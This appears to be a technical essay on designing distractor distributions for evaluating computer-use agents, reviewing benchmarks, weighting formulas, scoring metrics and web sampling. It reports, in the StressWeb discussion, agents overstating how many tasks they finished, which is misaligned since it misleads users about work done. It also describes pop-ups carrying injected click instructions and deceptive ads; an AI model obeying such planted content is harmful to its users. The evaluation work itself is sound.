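# Building realistic distractor distributions for evaluating computer-use agents

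## What distractors are and why their mix matters

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading a screen or a web page and then clicking, typing and scrolling. Anthropic pioneered such products with a beta programme in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI and Perplexity followed. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the jobs a user can hand over. It also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). That score counts partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, so no live advertising could interfere.

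A distractor is content or an event in the interface, such as an advertisement, a consent banner or a newsletter prompt, that the task does not need and that can lead the agent to take a wrong or wasted action. Evaluators add distractors to test pages to see how agents cope with them. In doing so, they choose a distractor distribution, which is the set of probabilities that distractors of each type, form, position and timing will appear, alone or together, in a set of pages or runs. This choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

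### What an agent observes

Agents differ in what they receive from the page. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) divides their observations into screen images and text. On the web, the text usually comes from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of page elements, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the interface made for screen readers. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) works from screenshots alone and clicks by giving coordinates. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), agents with the accessibility tree pick an element by its identifier, while screenshot-only agents must also locate it on the screen. *EntWorld* (2026) combines screenshots with parsed elements, giving each element's identifier, text description and position. In an example from *SCUBA* (2025), a DOM-reading agent receives a numbered list of links, buttons and input fields with their labels.

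Suppose an agent is asked to find out when a museum closes on Sunday. The museum's page loads with a consent banner across its lower half, offering "Accept all" and "Manage choices". The agent deals with the banner and scrolls towards the opening hours. An advertisement for city tours then slides in, with a large button reading "Check times". An agent that works only from screenshots sees the button under a small grey "Advertisement" label, and the cross that closes the box may be only a few pixels wide. An agent that reads the DOM may get the cross as a listed button, but it may also get "Check times" as a button without the label, because the label isn't clickable.

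In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading designs into live shopping sites and found traces of both effects. Screenshot-only agents had more trouble with pop-ups whose close button was hard to see. Agents that also read page elements were fooled more often by advertisements disguised as working buttons. In some of those cases, the software had drawn a box around the button that left out the word "Advertisement". The difficulty of a page can therefore depend on how the agent reads it.

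### A formal description

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, gave the problem a compact notation. At each step t the agent receives the state of the environment, s_t, and the user's goal, g, and picks an action, a_t, which produces the next state. They divide the state into two sets of content:

s_t = (c_use, c_dist)

Here c_use is whatever is useful or necessary for the goal, and c_dist is whatever is irrelevant to it and may suggest another target. The state also determines which actions are possible, and each is labeled gold if it serves the goal, distracted if it follows c_dist, and "other" otherwise. On the museum page, scrolling to the opening hours is gold, clicking "Check times" is distracted, and opening the gift shop is other.

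Whether an element is a distractor depends on the user's goal as well as the page. For a user who wants to book a city tour, the same advertisement might belong to c_use. A crawler therefore can't label an element a distractor for every task. It can record advertisements and overlays, but someone must then decide which tasks they are irrelevant to.

Scoring works slightly differently from labelling. Ma and colleagues mark a prediction as gold, distracted or invalid, and a prediction is invalid if it matches no action available on the screen. A valid click on something irrelevant fits none of these classes, which is one reason the three percentages need not add up to 100.

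When a pop-up covers the page, the gold action is to close it, so handling the distractor becomes a step of the task even though the pop-up itself is pure c_dist. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4v list the clickable elements before choosing one, the models often chose icons that were visible beside the pop-up but blocked by it, without closing the pop-up first. These runs failed even though the agent never followed the pop-up's suggestion, so an evaluator who counted only clicks on advertisements would miss them.

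### Faults, deceptive design and attacks

Ma and colleagues describe their setting as benign but risky: the user and agent mean well, and the environment contains unrelated material but isn't malicious. This excludes attacks, in which somebody alters the environment to steer the agent. They say an attacker needs access to the page and information about the user, such as the goal or action history. This suggests a workable test for ordinary distraction, which is whether the same content would have been there if the visitor had come for a different task or had been a person. A consent banner passes this test, but a box written to hijack this agent on this task does not.

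Unlike a distractor, a fault such as a lost network connection removes content from c_use and adds nothing tempting to c_dist. The agent has nothing to resist; it has to notice the failure and then wait, retry or report it. Benchmarks often test faults and distractors together. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu et al., 2026) applies nine "common corruptions" to desktop tasks, including pop-ups and subtitles but also network errors, accidental clicks and demands for a login. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao et al., 2026) separates external interruptions, such as pop-ups and system alerts, from rendering errors, frozen screens and the agent's own slips, which it simulates by overriding the agent's clicks. Both are reasonable tests of robustness, but an average over either one mixes the ability to ignore distractors with the ability to recover from faults.

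Distractors are harder to separate from deceptive designs. Guo and colleagues define dark patterns as manipulative designs that mislead users into choices at odds with their interests and intentions. One of their nine types is the "Pop-Up Ad", an unsolicited overlay that disrupts the current task, and most newsletter prompts would qualify. Under a narrower criterion, an advertisement is deceptive only if it misrepresents itself, for example by posing as the site's own checkout button. An advertisement with an honest label and a visible way out is then an ordinary distractor. Some cases are still borderline, such as an advertisement inserted in the study that was honestly marked "Sponsored" but misleadingly presented as a button reading "Start building your pizza".

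Benchmark designers' terms are a poor guide to what a benchmark covers, so an evaluator has to look at the individual distractors. Gan and colleagues call their test environments adversarial, although many of the pop-ups in them involve no adversary. Sun and colleagues exclude adversarial intent, yet their sample pop-up contains the text "Please click: (1480, 361)", an instruction in screen coordinates that no ordinary application would show to a person. To generate their benign distractions, Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to conceal the real purpose so that the text would seem "natural and trustworthy". In their separate attack experiment, they reworded the button for refusing an offer in emotionally charged language, a tactic they describe as common in apps.

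### Expected success

The notation of Ma and colleagues describes what is on one screen. It has no term for how often a given kind of distractor turns up, and any overall score needs one. Suppose an evaluator sorts page visits into K types by the distractor present, so that every visit falls into exactly one type. "No distractor" is a type, and a banner together with a video advertisement is a type of its own. Write p_k for the probability of type k and s_k for the agent's success rate when type k appears. Expected success is then

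S = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + … + p_K s_K

with the probabilities summing to one. The success rates depend on the agent and the tasks, and a laboratory can measure them. The probabilities depend on where the agent will work, and the evaluator must measure them elsewhere or assume them.

A plain average still has weights, since it sets every p_k to 1/K. Sun and colleagues define corruption robustness as an expectation over corruption types and tasks, but they do not say how probable each type is. Their average of 18.74% for the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the mean of ten figures, nine for corruptions and one for the clean condition. Equal weights are harmless in a summary of a test battery, but using this average to forecast performance on somebody's desktop would mean assuming that the network fails in one run out of ten and that only one run in ten is undisturbed.

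The mix of distractors can determine which agent scores higher. In an invented example, every visit has either a consent banner or a full-page countdown advertisement. Agent A completes 85% of tasks with the banner and 30% with the advertisement, while Agent B completes 82% and 75%.

| Consent banners | Countdown advertisements | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 78.5% |
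| 93.75% | 6.25% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

With equal weights, B wins by 21 points. With 95% banners, the same agents finish with A ahead by 0.6. The order flips when countdown advertisements make up 6.25% of visits, because at that share A's 3-point lead on banners offsets its 45-point deficit on the advertisements (3/(3 + 45) = 6.25%). A survey that put the share at 5%, give or take two points, could establish that the agents are close in use, but not which is better. The equally weighted score hides how close they are.

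Pages without distractors shrink such gaps further. If 60% of visits are to such pages and both agents complete 90% of the tasks on them, A's lead in the last row falls to about a quarter of a percentage point.

Real agents show similar crossings. Guo and colleagues ran the model Claude Sonnet 4 inside Browser Use, which reads page elements as well as screenshots, and inside Anthropic's own screenshot-only tool. Browser Use avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements and 46.7% of disguised ones, while the screenshot-only tool avoided 65.5% and 83.9%. If avoidance replaces success in the formula, Browser Use leads only when pop-ups make up more than about 57% of the mix. This is weak evidence about the two systems, which date from 2025, because the benchmark has 313 tasks spread over nine types and no difference between agents on a single type survived the correction for multiple comparisons. It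 still suggests that the crossing in the invented example is plausible, because what helped against one distractor seems to have hurt against the other.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

Benchmark designers often call their distractors realistic, which can mean three different things. It can mean that a distractor occurs as often in the test as in the target population, which is the set of page visits or tasks the score is meant to represent. It can mean that the distractor looks and behaves like those on actual pages. Or it can mean that falling for it causes the same kind of damage as it would outside the test.

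Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 25 of 29 participants believed that the inserted designs came from the websites themselves. This is good evidence about appearance but not about frequency, because the researchers placed an insertion on the critical path of every task. Gan and colleagues had annotators check whether each disturbance could plausibly occur on a real phone, but a plausible disturbance might occur only twice a year.

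A distractor's appearance affects the success rates s_k, sometimes heavily. In a small attack experiment on eight goals by Ma and colleagues, rewording the refusal button raised GPT-4o's share of distracted actions on pop-ups from 5% to 33%. "Pop-up" is therefore too broad a type to have a single success rate, and the distribution has to cover appearance as well as type.

Harm should be measured separately, because a success rate treats all failures alike. Guo and colleagues count clicking "Click for details" on a pop-up as one failure, the same as leaving a $99.99-a-year subscription ticked. Ma and colleagues leave the severity of consequences to future work. The simplest fix is to multiply each distractor type's probability by the chance of a harmful action and the cost of that action, then add up the results. In the invented example, suppose half of the failures on countdown advertisements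 end in an unwanted $40 purchase. At a 5% share, agent A then costs its user an average of 70 cents per visit and agent B 25 cents, although A completes slightly more tasks.

### Stress tests and estimates of use

An evaluation needs the probabilities p_k if it is meant to estimate how often an agent will succeed for some population of users. A stress test doesn't need them, because it measures s_k, how the agent performs when a given distractor appears. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can get past a countdown advertisement learns nothing from the 95% of visits that have none.

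Oversampling rare distractors also makes estimates of success rates more precise. At a natural rate of 5%, 200 runs would contain about ten countdown advertisements. If the true success rate is 30%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 14 percentage points, while 100 runs with the advertisement would bring that under 5. Testing at natural frequencies therefore gives the least information about rare distractors, even when their consequences are serious.

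A stress test still needs distractors that resemble real ones, because an agent's success rate against an unrealistic pop-up is weak evidence of how it would handle real pop-ups. The result also applies only to tasks where a distractor appears. Gan and colleagues pair each of 236 phone tasks with disturbed versions designed to remain solvable, so that they can attribute a drop in success to the disturbance. With three attempts allowed per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 74.2% to 64.8% under external interruptions, a drop of 9.4 points. If interruptions of this kind hit one task in twenty, they would lower the agent's success rate in use by about half a point, and if they hit half of all tasks, by nearly five.

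## How existing benchmarks choose their distractors

Most published benchmarks of distraction are stress tests. Their designers list distractors, run the agent with one distractor at a time, and compare the results with runs that have none. The number of runs with each distractor sets its weight in the overall score. Both the lists and the weights come mainly from the designers' judgement.

### From single screenshots to live interruptions

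Ma and colleagues' 2024 data set has 1,198 separate questions, each of which gives the agent a screenshot and a goal and asks it to name the next action. The team chose four scenarios they considered common. In 662 items a pop-up box covers part of a shop's homepage, and in 250 a false result sits among genuine search results. Another 176 show an invented product in a list of recommendations, and 110 show a chat window in which other people's messages suggest a different action. Given a plain prompt, the ten models tested, all from that period, followed the distractor in 7% to 28% of items. SeeClick, a model trained for screen control, had the lowest figure, but this makes it look less distractible than it was, because nearly half of its answers matched no available action.

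Each item ends after one answer, so the data set can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and go back. GUI-Robust, a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues with 5,318 tasks on desktop programs and websites, has longer sequences but a related weakness. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as static because the designers insert a picture of an alert or pop-up into a recorded sequence of screens, and the agent sees the next correct screen even if its last answer was wrong. The paper reports that fewer than 4% of the cases, about 210 at most, contain an anomaly.

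D-GARA tests agents on a running Android system, where a wrong choice has consequences. Before each step, its software checks the text on the screen against a set of rules. One rule for a map application triggers when at least three of the labels "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" are present. A dialog then requests permission to use the phone's location. If the agent accepts, the phone opens the settings page, and if it refuses, the application closes. Either way, the agent has to return to where it was. After every action, the software checks the screen for the goal state, such as a video marked "Liked", so an agent that takes a detour still succeeds if it eventually reaches that state.

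Some benchmarks from 2026 add disturbances to desktop and website tasks. AgentHijack, by Sun and colleagues, applies nine corruptions to each of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld, which uses ordinary Ubuntu programs, producing 3,321 disturbed tasks. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 tasks and used software to generate ten working websites for them, including a shop, a calendar and a ride-hailing service. Agents attempt each task on a clean version of the site and under each of six perturbations.

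Of the benchmarks covered here, *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest list of distractors. It adds 42 types of "noise" to saved copies of sites such as Amazon and the BBC and to open-source Android applications, with 172 web tasks and 35 mobile ones. The researchers ran seven agent frameworks (the software that connects a language model to the screen and the controls) three times on every task with the noise and three times without it.

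### Where the types come from

None of these teams reports surveying pages or devices to build its list. Sun and colleagues justify their nine corruptions by saying that people frequently encounter them in daily computer use. Wu and colleagues write that they sampled from patterns "commonly observed in real-world device environments", but they name no collection and give no counts. Many entries, such as consent banners, don't need a survey to show that they exist. But without one, an evaluator can't tell whether a list omits common distractors or includes very rare ones.

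Bai and colleagues began from the agent instead of the web. They divide each step of an agent's work into seeing the page, selecting an action and having that action carried out, and they provide two perturbations for each stage:

- For seeing, one version of the site has rotated, resized and shifted elements, and another has a cluttered DOM with hidden or decoy elements.
- For selecting, some buttons respond only to a double click, with a notice to that effect in one version and without it in the other.
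- For execution, either clicks and text entries fail at random or pop-ups interrupt the task.

This is a sensible way to find out where an agent fails. But sites that require double clicks make up a third of the list, far more than you would expect in ordinary browsing, and only the pop-ups are clearly distractors.

A benchmark can present a common type of distractor in an unusual form. For the AgentHijack pop-up, Sun and colleagues adopted a design from a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on attacking agents with pop-ups. The default box measures 960 by 540 pixels, a quarter of the screen, and contains an instruction to click at a given position to install an extension. According to the published algorithm, the program draws this box on the screenshot without opening a window on the desktop, so a click on its "OK" button should land on whatever is underneath. An agent should ignore such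 a box but has to close a consent banner that blocks the page, so success with one may be a poor predictor of success with the other.

The names of the other defaults can also be misleading. "Marks", which are supposed to imitate animations such as screensavers, are 50 red stars scattered over the screen. "Verification" is a locked screen. The prompt for the general-purpose models includes the computer's password, so the lock only adds a step for them. The prompt for the UI-TARS models, which specialise in screen control, doesn't include the password, so the lock can leave them unable to continue.

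RealGUINoise's web list mixes ordinary distractors, such as consent banners, autoplaying videos and pop-ups with a tiny closing cross, with small fonts, blurred pages, slow loading and error messages. It also includes deliberately deceptive entries, such as a false search bar. In two example runs, an agent that used an inserted search box or clicked a misleading banner landed on a page reading "You are hijacked!". Wu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with dark patterns and call such entries "deception-adjacent". They point out that they fixed all the noise before testing and did not tune it against any model. This separates it from an adaptive attack, but doesn't show that a visitor to Google or the BBC would encounter the false search bar.

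### How often each type appears

The five designs give their distractors very different weights.

| Source | Benchmark | Types | Tasks or items | Frequency of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2024 data set | 4 scenarios | 1,198 | A distractor in every item; 55% are pop-ups |
| Chen and colleagues | D-GARA | 5 categories | 152 | An interruption in every disturbed task; 71% concern the network or system resources |
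| Sun and colleagues | AgentHijack | 9 | 369 | Every type on every task |
| Bai and colleagues | StressWeb | 6 | 149 | Every type on every task |
| Wu and colleagues | RealGUINoise | 42 | 207 | About five tasks per type on average |

Pop-ups dominate the 2024 data set partly because the team wrote three layouts for them, with 208 to 234 items each. If the team had written only one, as it did for the search page, pop-ups would have made up roughly 30% of the items. The headline percentages would have been calculated over a different mix of items, even with the same agents.

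Only Chen and colleagues defend their weights as an estimate of real frequency. In D-GARA, network problems account for 42.8% of interruptions and system resources, such as low-battery warnings, for 28.3%. Update prompts and feedback forms make up 10.5%, and application crashes and permission dialogs 9.2% each. The team says these shares reflect what users experience, because connection trouble and low batteries affect people in any application. That is a reasonable guess, but they cite no measurement. None of the other designs in the table bases its frequencies on measurements either.

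Even a perfect set of shares would supply only half of the distribution. D-GARA's percentages describe the mix of interruptions given that one occurs, and in the disturbed condition one always does. To get the probability p_k that a task meets interruption type k, an evaluator must multiply its share by the probability that a task meets any interruption:

p_k = P(interruption) × P(type k | interruption)

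The benchmark's shares are compatible with different overall rates of interruption. If interruptions occurred in 10% of tasks, network problems would affect 4.3% of tasks and permission dialogs 0.9%. If they occurred in 50%, the figures would be 21.4% and 4.6%.

StressWeb specifies how often its perturbations occur as well as listing them, but it uses a rate chosen to produce moderate stress. In the version with unreliable execution, each action fails with probability 0.35, so an agent would need about 1.5 attempts per successful action on average (1/0.65). The human testers, who were computer science graduate students, completed every task, averaging 7.0 steps on the clean sites, 10.3 with failures and 9.7 with pop-ups. If closing a pop-up takes one click, they met between two and three pop-ups per task on average. Some websites are that intrusive, though Bai and colleagues describe their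 perturbations only as "controlled abstractions" of real variability.

They also note that they applied the perturbations one at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. AgentHijack also applies one at a time. On a real page, a consent banner may cover an autoplaying video, and a newsletter prompt may appear once the visitor scrolls. Success rates for single distractors don't show how such a combination affects an agent. The combined effect could be larger than the sum of the separate effects if the agent runs out of steps after the third overlay, or smaller if closing the banner also stops the video.

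Including many noise types also leaves few tasks for each. RealGUINoise has an average of five tasks per type and reports losses of up to 100% for individual types, including incoming calls and notifications at the top of a phone screen. Each of the two mobile agents solved 14 of the 35 mobile tasks under clean conditions. Across the seven mobile noise types, that averages four clean successes per type for the two agents combined, so a loss of 100% may mean about four failures.

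Finally, a reported average can include the clean score, which is measured without distractors. Sun and colleagues report an average of 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which would be 18.13% without the clean score. The averages in StressWeb include the clean score for seven of the eight models but not for Claude Haiku 4.5. Including it would raise Haiku's average from 34.6% to 35.8%, above GLM-4.6V's 35.2%.

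### What happened to the agents

Every benchmark found that disturbances lower success, but the size of the drop varies so much that an overall figure is nearly meaningless. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model from 2025, completed 24.21% of AgentHijack's tasks under clean conditions, 23.31% with the red stars and 10.28% with pop-ups. Out of 369 tasks, it completed about three fewer with the stars and more than 50 fewer with the pop-ups. In one published example, the agent clicked the pop-up even though it did not cover the button the agent needed.

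Pop-ups did less damage in tests by Bai and colleagues. Across eight models, most of them from late 2025, the average share of completed checkpoints fell from about 54% to 43%, a loss of a fifth, compared with 58% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B in AgentHijack. The models, tasks and scoring rules differ, and so do the pop-ups, since one set interrupts the task with various prompts and the other contains an instruction to click. An evaluator therefore can't simply use either figure as the success rate for newsletter prompts.

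How a dialog can be dismissed may matter more than what it is about. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an update prompt offered "Install Now" and "Close", agents usually chose "Close" and carried on. They then removed "Close", so the agent had to go through the update and return to its task. Among the tasks it had solved without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved 96.15% when the dialogs had two buttons but only 41.27% when they had one. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the share fell from 82.35% to 9.30%. These are small models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Still, removing the button made a larger difference than most changes of distractor type in these benchmarks, so a survey of overlays should record whether each one has a dismiss button.

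Agents' rankings also depend on the type of disturbance. In AgentHijack, the older UI-TARS-7B-DPO trails UI-TARS-1.5-7B by 8 points on clean tasks but leads it by nearly 3 with pop-ups. In StressWeb, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost level on the clean sites, at 55.5% and 55.0%. GPT-5.2 leads by 7.5 points when elements are rotated and shifted, but Opus leads by 10 when buttons need a double click and a notice says so. Anyone who averages these results is choosing how much each disturbance counts, perhaps without meaning to.

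Double clicks produced the largest losses in StressWeb. The average score was 31.3% with the notice and 26.2% without it. Agents often repeated the same useless action, in one case 92 times in a row. They also overestimated their success, and in the worst condition they reported finishing 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed. These failures concern an agent's ability to learn from feedback, and they would lower an overall "robustness" score even for an agent that never clicked on an advertisement.

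The most recent results come from Wu and colleagues, who published in September 2026 and tested six frameworks with GPT-5.5 and a seventh with Claude Opus 4.8. Even these models predate GPT-6 Astra. Under noise, the frameworks lost between 13.8% (OpenManus) and 78.6% (AppAgent) of their clean scores. AppAgent, one of the two mobile agents, fell from 14 solved tasks to 3. The other, Mobile-Agent-E, fell from 14 to 9, so the clean scores did not show how differently the two would react to noise.

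By category, the average loss was 16.0% for visual noise, 23.1% for behavioural, 26.7% for logical and 35.3% for temporal. These averages depend on which distractors each category includes, so the low visual figure does not show that banners and advertisements are the mildest problem. The visual category contains consent banners and autoplaying videos, but also blurred pages, which had almost no effect, and a page embedded in nested frames, which caused a total loss. The temporal category combines phone calls with slow or broken pages.

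How an agent selects its targets may explain part of the variation. Under visual noise, the three frameworks that click on screen coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their clean score, while the three that first pick an element from a list lost 20.0% to 62.5%. This fits the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that a distractor's harm can depend on what the agent receives from the page. But the frameworks differ in many other ways, and OpenManus, which works through tool calls, lost only 6.2%. Wu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

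Training on a particular set of distractors can reduce these losses, though it's hard to know how far the improvement extends to other distractors. Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 128 tasks from AgentHijack, with random visual disturbances, and also had the trained model watch for changes in the environment. The score with pop-ups rose from 10.28% to 21.51%. The system also did better than the untrained model with two other pop-up texts, which suggests that it had learned more than how to handle one sentence. But all three pop-ups were variants of the same painted box, and a box that can be closed might have given a different result.

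### How scoring changes the size of a loss

RealGUINoise uses Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. For a user who runs the agent once, this measure can hide much of the damage. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability q, then

Pass@3 = 1 − (1 − q)³

Suppose a distractor lowers an agent's success rate on a single run from 80% to 50%, a relative loss of 37.5%. Pass@3 falls only from 99.2% to 87.5%, a relative loss of 11.8%. For a weak agent that drops from 10% to 5%, the relative loss is 50% on a single run and still 47% under Pass@3. Pass@3 therefore makes strong agents appear more robust than weak ones even when their single-run losses are similar. Runs on the same task are unlikely to be fully independent, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

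A low step limit can fail an agent that would have recovered from a distractor. Wu and colleagues stop each run after ten steps, where a step is one cycle of the framework and may contain several clicks. Human testers finished all the pilot tasks within this limit, but an agent that loses time on a distractor may run out of steps before it can recover. In one published example, the agent clicked a misleading banner, tried to find a dress in the page's source code, returned to the shop and entered the right search, and then reached the limit. With fifteen steps, it might have succeeded. Bai and colleagues allow 100 steps, so their scores include more of these recoveries. A benchmark meant to predict results in real use should give the agent about as much time as its users would.

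GPT-5.5 also judged all RealGUINoise runs. In a pilot study, it agreed with human annotators on 94.44% of decisions about success and 97.22% about safety. These percentages correspond to 34 and 35 out of 36, so the sample may have been that small. The main worry in comparing clean and disturbed runs is that the judge might make more mistakes in one condition than in the other, which a few dozen cases can't rule out. Its instructions are also lenient in one respect, because an agent passes if it performs the correct action at any point, even if it later becomes confused. StressWeb and D-GARA use programs to check the state of the page or application, which avoids this problem but requires someone to write a condition for every task or group of tasks.

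Wu and colleagues score safety separately, as the share of runs without any unsafe action or consequence. The framework Claude Computer Use fell from 98.6% to 78.6% on this measure. Part of such a drop can come from the agent just clicking on a misleading element, because the "You are hijacked!" page stands in for an unsafe consequence. The score treats such a click the same as an unwanted purchase, so it is a poor measure of how much a distractor would harm a user.

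Ordinary variation between runs can also look like an effect of distraction. D-GARA's main measure, the robust success rate, is the share of tasks solved without interruptions that the agent also solved with them. UI-TARS-1.5-72B scored 48.05%. The published percentages imply that it solved 77 of 152 tasks without interruptions and 60 with them, but only 37 both times, so it lost 40 tasks and gained 23. An interruption such as a battery warning is unlikely to have helped it solve those 23 tasks, so most of the gains were probably due to chance, and some of the losses must have been too. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly lost 32 tasks and gained 14. A second set of runs without interruptions would show how many tasks each agent fails to solve again even when nothing interrupts it.

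The same control is missing from the third RealGUINoise measure, the Action Difference Rate. The judge lines up the disturbed run with the clean one and counts the steps that were replaced, left out or added:

ADR = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / steps in the clean run

A value of 0 means the two runs match, and 1 means there are as many edits as steps in the clean run. When both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81. Wu and colleagues infer from this that noise changes an agent's behaviour even when it doesn't change the outcome. That may be right, especially for pop-ups with a tiny closing cross, where the figure was 1.60, compared with 0.24 for a shadow behind the text. But agents can also take different routes to the same goal on an undisturbed page, and the paper gives no ADR for pairs of clean runs. The measure also counts a necessary click on "Close" as a difference. A low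 ADR can also accompany poor performance. AppAgent had the lowest average of the seven frameworks, 0.79, and solved the smallest share of tasks under noise.

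## Choosing which part of the web to sample

To measure the probabilities p_k instead of assuming them, an evaluator has to decide what to count and where to look. The list the evaluator draws from, called the sampling frame, rarely matches the target population, because public lists contain sites or pages while most benchmarks score tasks.

### Sites, pages, visits and tasks

Imagine ten sites that have 1,000 pages between them and receive 1,000 page visits a day. Two of the sites show the same consent banner to every visitor. They are popular but small, with 40 pages and 500 daily visits between them. The banner therefore appears on 20% of sites, 4% of pages and 50% of page visits. If site i receives v_i visits and shows the banner on a share b_i of them, the last figure is

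share of visits = (v_1 b_1 + v_2 b_2 + … + v_10 b_10) / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_10)

The share of sites leaves out v_i, so it counts every site equally. The two figures would agree here only if sites with the banner received as many visits, on average, as sites without it.

The banner's frequency also depends on whether it is counted by task, page visit or step. Suppose half of all tasks begin on a site with the banner, and each task takes the agent through five pages in twenty steps. Closing the banner on the first page takes one step and removes it for the rest of the task. The banner then appears in 50% of tasks, 10% of page visits and 2.5% of steps.

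Benchmarks score whole tasks, so p_k should normally be a share of tasks, which can't be calculated from a rate per page visit alone. Suppose a distractor appears on 10% of page visits and every task covers five pages. If it always appears on all five pages of a task or on none, 10% of tasks include it. If it appears independently on each page, 41% do (1 − 0.9⁵), and if it never appears twice in the same task, 50% do. Crawling single pages doesn't show which case applies. A better crawl follows several links on each site in one browser session and records the order in which distractors appear.

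The evaluator also has to decide whether to sample the pages people visit or the pages agents visit. People spend much of their online time on video and social sites, while an agent may mostly compare prices and fill in forms. A company that runs an agent can draw tasks from its own logs, if its users agree, and visit the pages those tasks require. Outside researchers usually have to start from a public list of sites and pick the kinds that suit their tasks.

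### What the public lists contain

Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues publish *Tranco*, a daily ranking of one million domains made for researchers. Its standard list has one entry per registered name, so shop.example.com and help.example.com both fall under example.com. According to Tranco's *Methodology*, the ranking combines five other lists over 30 days. On each list, a domain in place N earns 1/N points.

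Only one of the five lists, Google's, counts browser visits. Another counts the networks that link to a domain. The other three use requests to DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Software makes these requests even when nobody opens a page, so Tranco includes infrastructure domains, which nobody browses.

Some entries may not work at all. Le Pochat and colleagues introduced the ranking in *TRANCO* (2018) and tested four existing lists, including Cisco Umbrella, which is still one of Tranco's sources. They could not reach 28% of Umbrella's entries, and 26% of those they reached returned a page under 512 bytes, which often looks empty. A survey of distractors would count an empty page as one without advertisements. Tranco now has an optional filter that removes much of this problem by keeping only sites people regularly visit in Chrome. Each list also has a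 permanent identifier, so other researchers can sample from the same one.

The Chrome User Experience Report (CrUX), a monthly data set from Google, is closer to what people browse. It contains only websites, about 18 million in June 2023, and ranks them by traffic from Chrome users. The public ranks are coarse, such as the top 1,000 or top 5,000, so an evaluator can use them to group sites by popularity but can't tell how many visits each site receives.

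Google's *CrUX methodology* explains that the data come from Chrome users on desktop computers and Android who share usage statistics and sync their browsing history without a passphrase. The data exclude Chrome on iPhones and other browsers such as Edge. To be included, a site needs a minimum number of visitors, which Google doesn't disclose, and a home page that search engines are allowed to index. The indexing requirement excludes many of the internal company systems in which agents do office work.

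Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, reaches many more obscure sites but has no data on visits. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or about 53 pages per host, where a host is a full name such as shop.example.com. Common Crawl's software chooses addresses partly by how central they are in the network of links, and it obeys site owners' instructions to crawlers. Common Crawl also publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers. If sites that depend on advertising revenue opt out more often than others, a sample from the archive will contain too few advertisements.

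The archive stores what the server sent, before any scripts ran. Many advertisements and consent banners appear only after scripts run in a browser, so searching the stored pages would miss them. An evaluator can still draw addresses from the archive and open the live pages.

### Drawing the sample

Most researchers take the most popular sites. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, reviewed 107 studies of web security and found that 87 used the top N entries of a list. Only seven drew a plain random sample. Four rarer designs mixed the two, for example by taking the top 5,000 and adding a random selection from the rest. The team also tested systematic sampling, which takes entries at fixed intervals, and stratified sampling, which draws from each range of ranks in proportion to its size.

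To compare these eight strategies, Zhang and colleagues crawled the first 500,000 Tranco domains in autumn 2025, opening up to 250 pages on each, and recorded security faults such as poorly protected cookies. They then drew samples from the results and measured how far each sample's estimate was from the figure for the full list.

The top N estimate was off by up to 8.7 percentage points, and by up to 10.6 when the researchers treated only the first 10,000 or 20,000 domains as the population. Random, systematic and stratified samples of the full list had root mean square errors below 0.3 points, compared with 2.6 for top N.

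Taking more of the top sites did not reliably make the sample more representative. According to the published counts, at least one fault appeared in 39.3% of the first 10,000 domains, 41.7% of the first 200,000 and 39.0% of all 500,000. The close match at 10,000 was partly luck, because errors for individual faults cancelled out. Missing protection against clickjacking, in which a hostile page embeds another site invisibly, was more common in the first 10,000 domains than in the full set (11.8% against 9.7%), while encryption faults were about half as common (0.47% against 0.88%).

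The top N part biased the mixed designs. In a pool of 5,000 top domains and 5,000 random ones, the top domains make up half of the sample but only 1% of the list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing brings no advantage, which is true of a simple pool, but weighting each part by its share of the list would remove the bias.

Choosing the wrong list caused more error than choosing the wrong sampling strategy. Zhang and colleagues processed 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl, about half of those in the October 2025 archive, and found a faulty security header (an instruction that a server sends with a page) on 54.7%. Random samples from Tranco gave rates that were typically 16.5 percentage points too low, and 19.6 at worst. Larger samples did not close the gap, and a constant correction would not work because some faults were more common on Tranco than in Common Crawl.

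Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. The published Tranco rates divide the number of affected domains by all domains on the list, including the roughly 20% that returned nothing to the crawler. An unreachable domain therefore counts as one without faults, while Common Crawl contains only hosts that answered. If the Tranco rate covered only domains that answered, the typical gap would shrink from 16.5 points to about 7. A survey of distractors could easily make the same mistake by recording a page that failed to load as a page without a banner.

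These errors concern server settings, so their sizes don't carry over to distractors such as advertisements. Their cause probably applies to distractors too, because a top N sample will misjudge anything that varies with popularity. Advertising plausibly varies with popularity, but these data don't show how strongly or in which direction.

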